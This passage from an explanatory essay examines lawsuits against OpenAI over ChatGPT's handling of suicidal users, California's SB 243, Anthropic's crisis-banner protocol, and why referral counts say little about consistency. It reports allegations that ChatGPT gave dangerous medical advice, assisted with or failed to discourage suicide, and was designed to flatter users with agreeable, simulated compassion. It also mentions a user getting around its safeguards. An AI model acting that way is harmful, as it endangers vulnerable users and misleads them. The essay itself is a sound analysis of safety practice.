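OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

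Both sides' figures could be correct. A chatbot can refer someone to help many times and still respond harmfully in between, and many of the 1,275 mentions could have been attempts to help. Neither total shows what ChatGPT wrote when it mattered most, or whether the referrals became less frequent as the conversations went on. It is also unclear how repeated referrals affect a user who keeps ignoring them, though he might learn to treat them as a formality before the conversation he wants.

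Later cases focus more on what OpenAI led users to believe. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The suits also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and that it gave dangerous medical advice and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide.

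The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If this is true, steady warmth could cause more overreliance than unpredictable responses do, because a user who always gets a kind reply has little reason to suspect that the advice varies.

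OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Florida had brought the first state suit in June, and a California court is handling many of the private cases together. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on those cases because, it says, initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

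These are still allegations. Even if the courts accept them, lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots respond badly, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. The cases can, however, provide evidence that companies rarely publish, such as long conversations with one user and internal records of what the detectors flagged.

### Whether published crisis protocols make escalation predictable

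California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, was among the first laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. It applies to companion chatbots, defined broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. As enacted, it requires their operators to do the following:

- Since 1 January 2026, they must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
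- They must publish details of the protocol on their website.
- From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

Anthropic has published a protocol that lists three situations that can trigger Claude's crisis banner: the user may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, asking how to help someone else, or working on fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist who has read it would know that the banner does not necessarily mean Claude thinks she is in danger.

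The protocol does not specify how strong a sign of risk must be before the banner appears, and it omits the two-hour pause between banners. Anthropic also says it regularly updates its detection systems. A user could therefore predict which kinds of conversation may trigger a banner, but not whether her next message will. Few people are likely to read a protocol before a crisis, so a short explanation beside the banner would probably reach more people.

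Publishing exact rules for alerts to a relative would risk teaching users to hide a plan, as in the earlier chatbot example. Publishing exact rules for banners would carry less of this risk.

The annual count of referrals won't measure consistency either. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100,000 messages about suicidal thoughts, half of them explicit and half only hints. The first chatbot gives a referral for every explicit message and for none of the hints. The second gives one for a random half of each group. Both companies would report 50,000 referrals, although the first chatbot fails everyone who hints and the second is unpredictable for everyone.

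Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to release a Community Safety Report in 2027. To help users judge when to rely on ChatGPT, the report would need to show how consistent ChatGPT's referrals are when the same prompt is repeated and when it is reworded.
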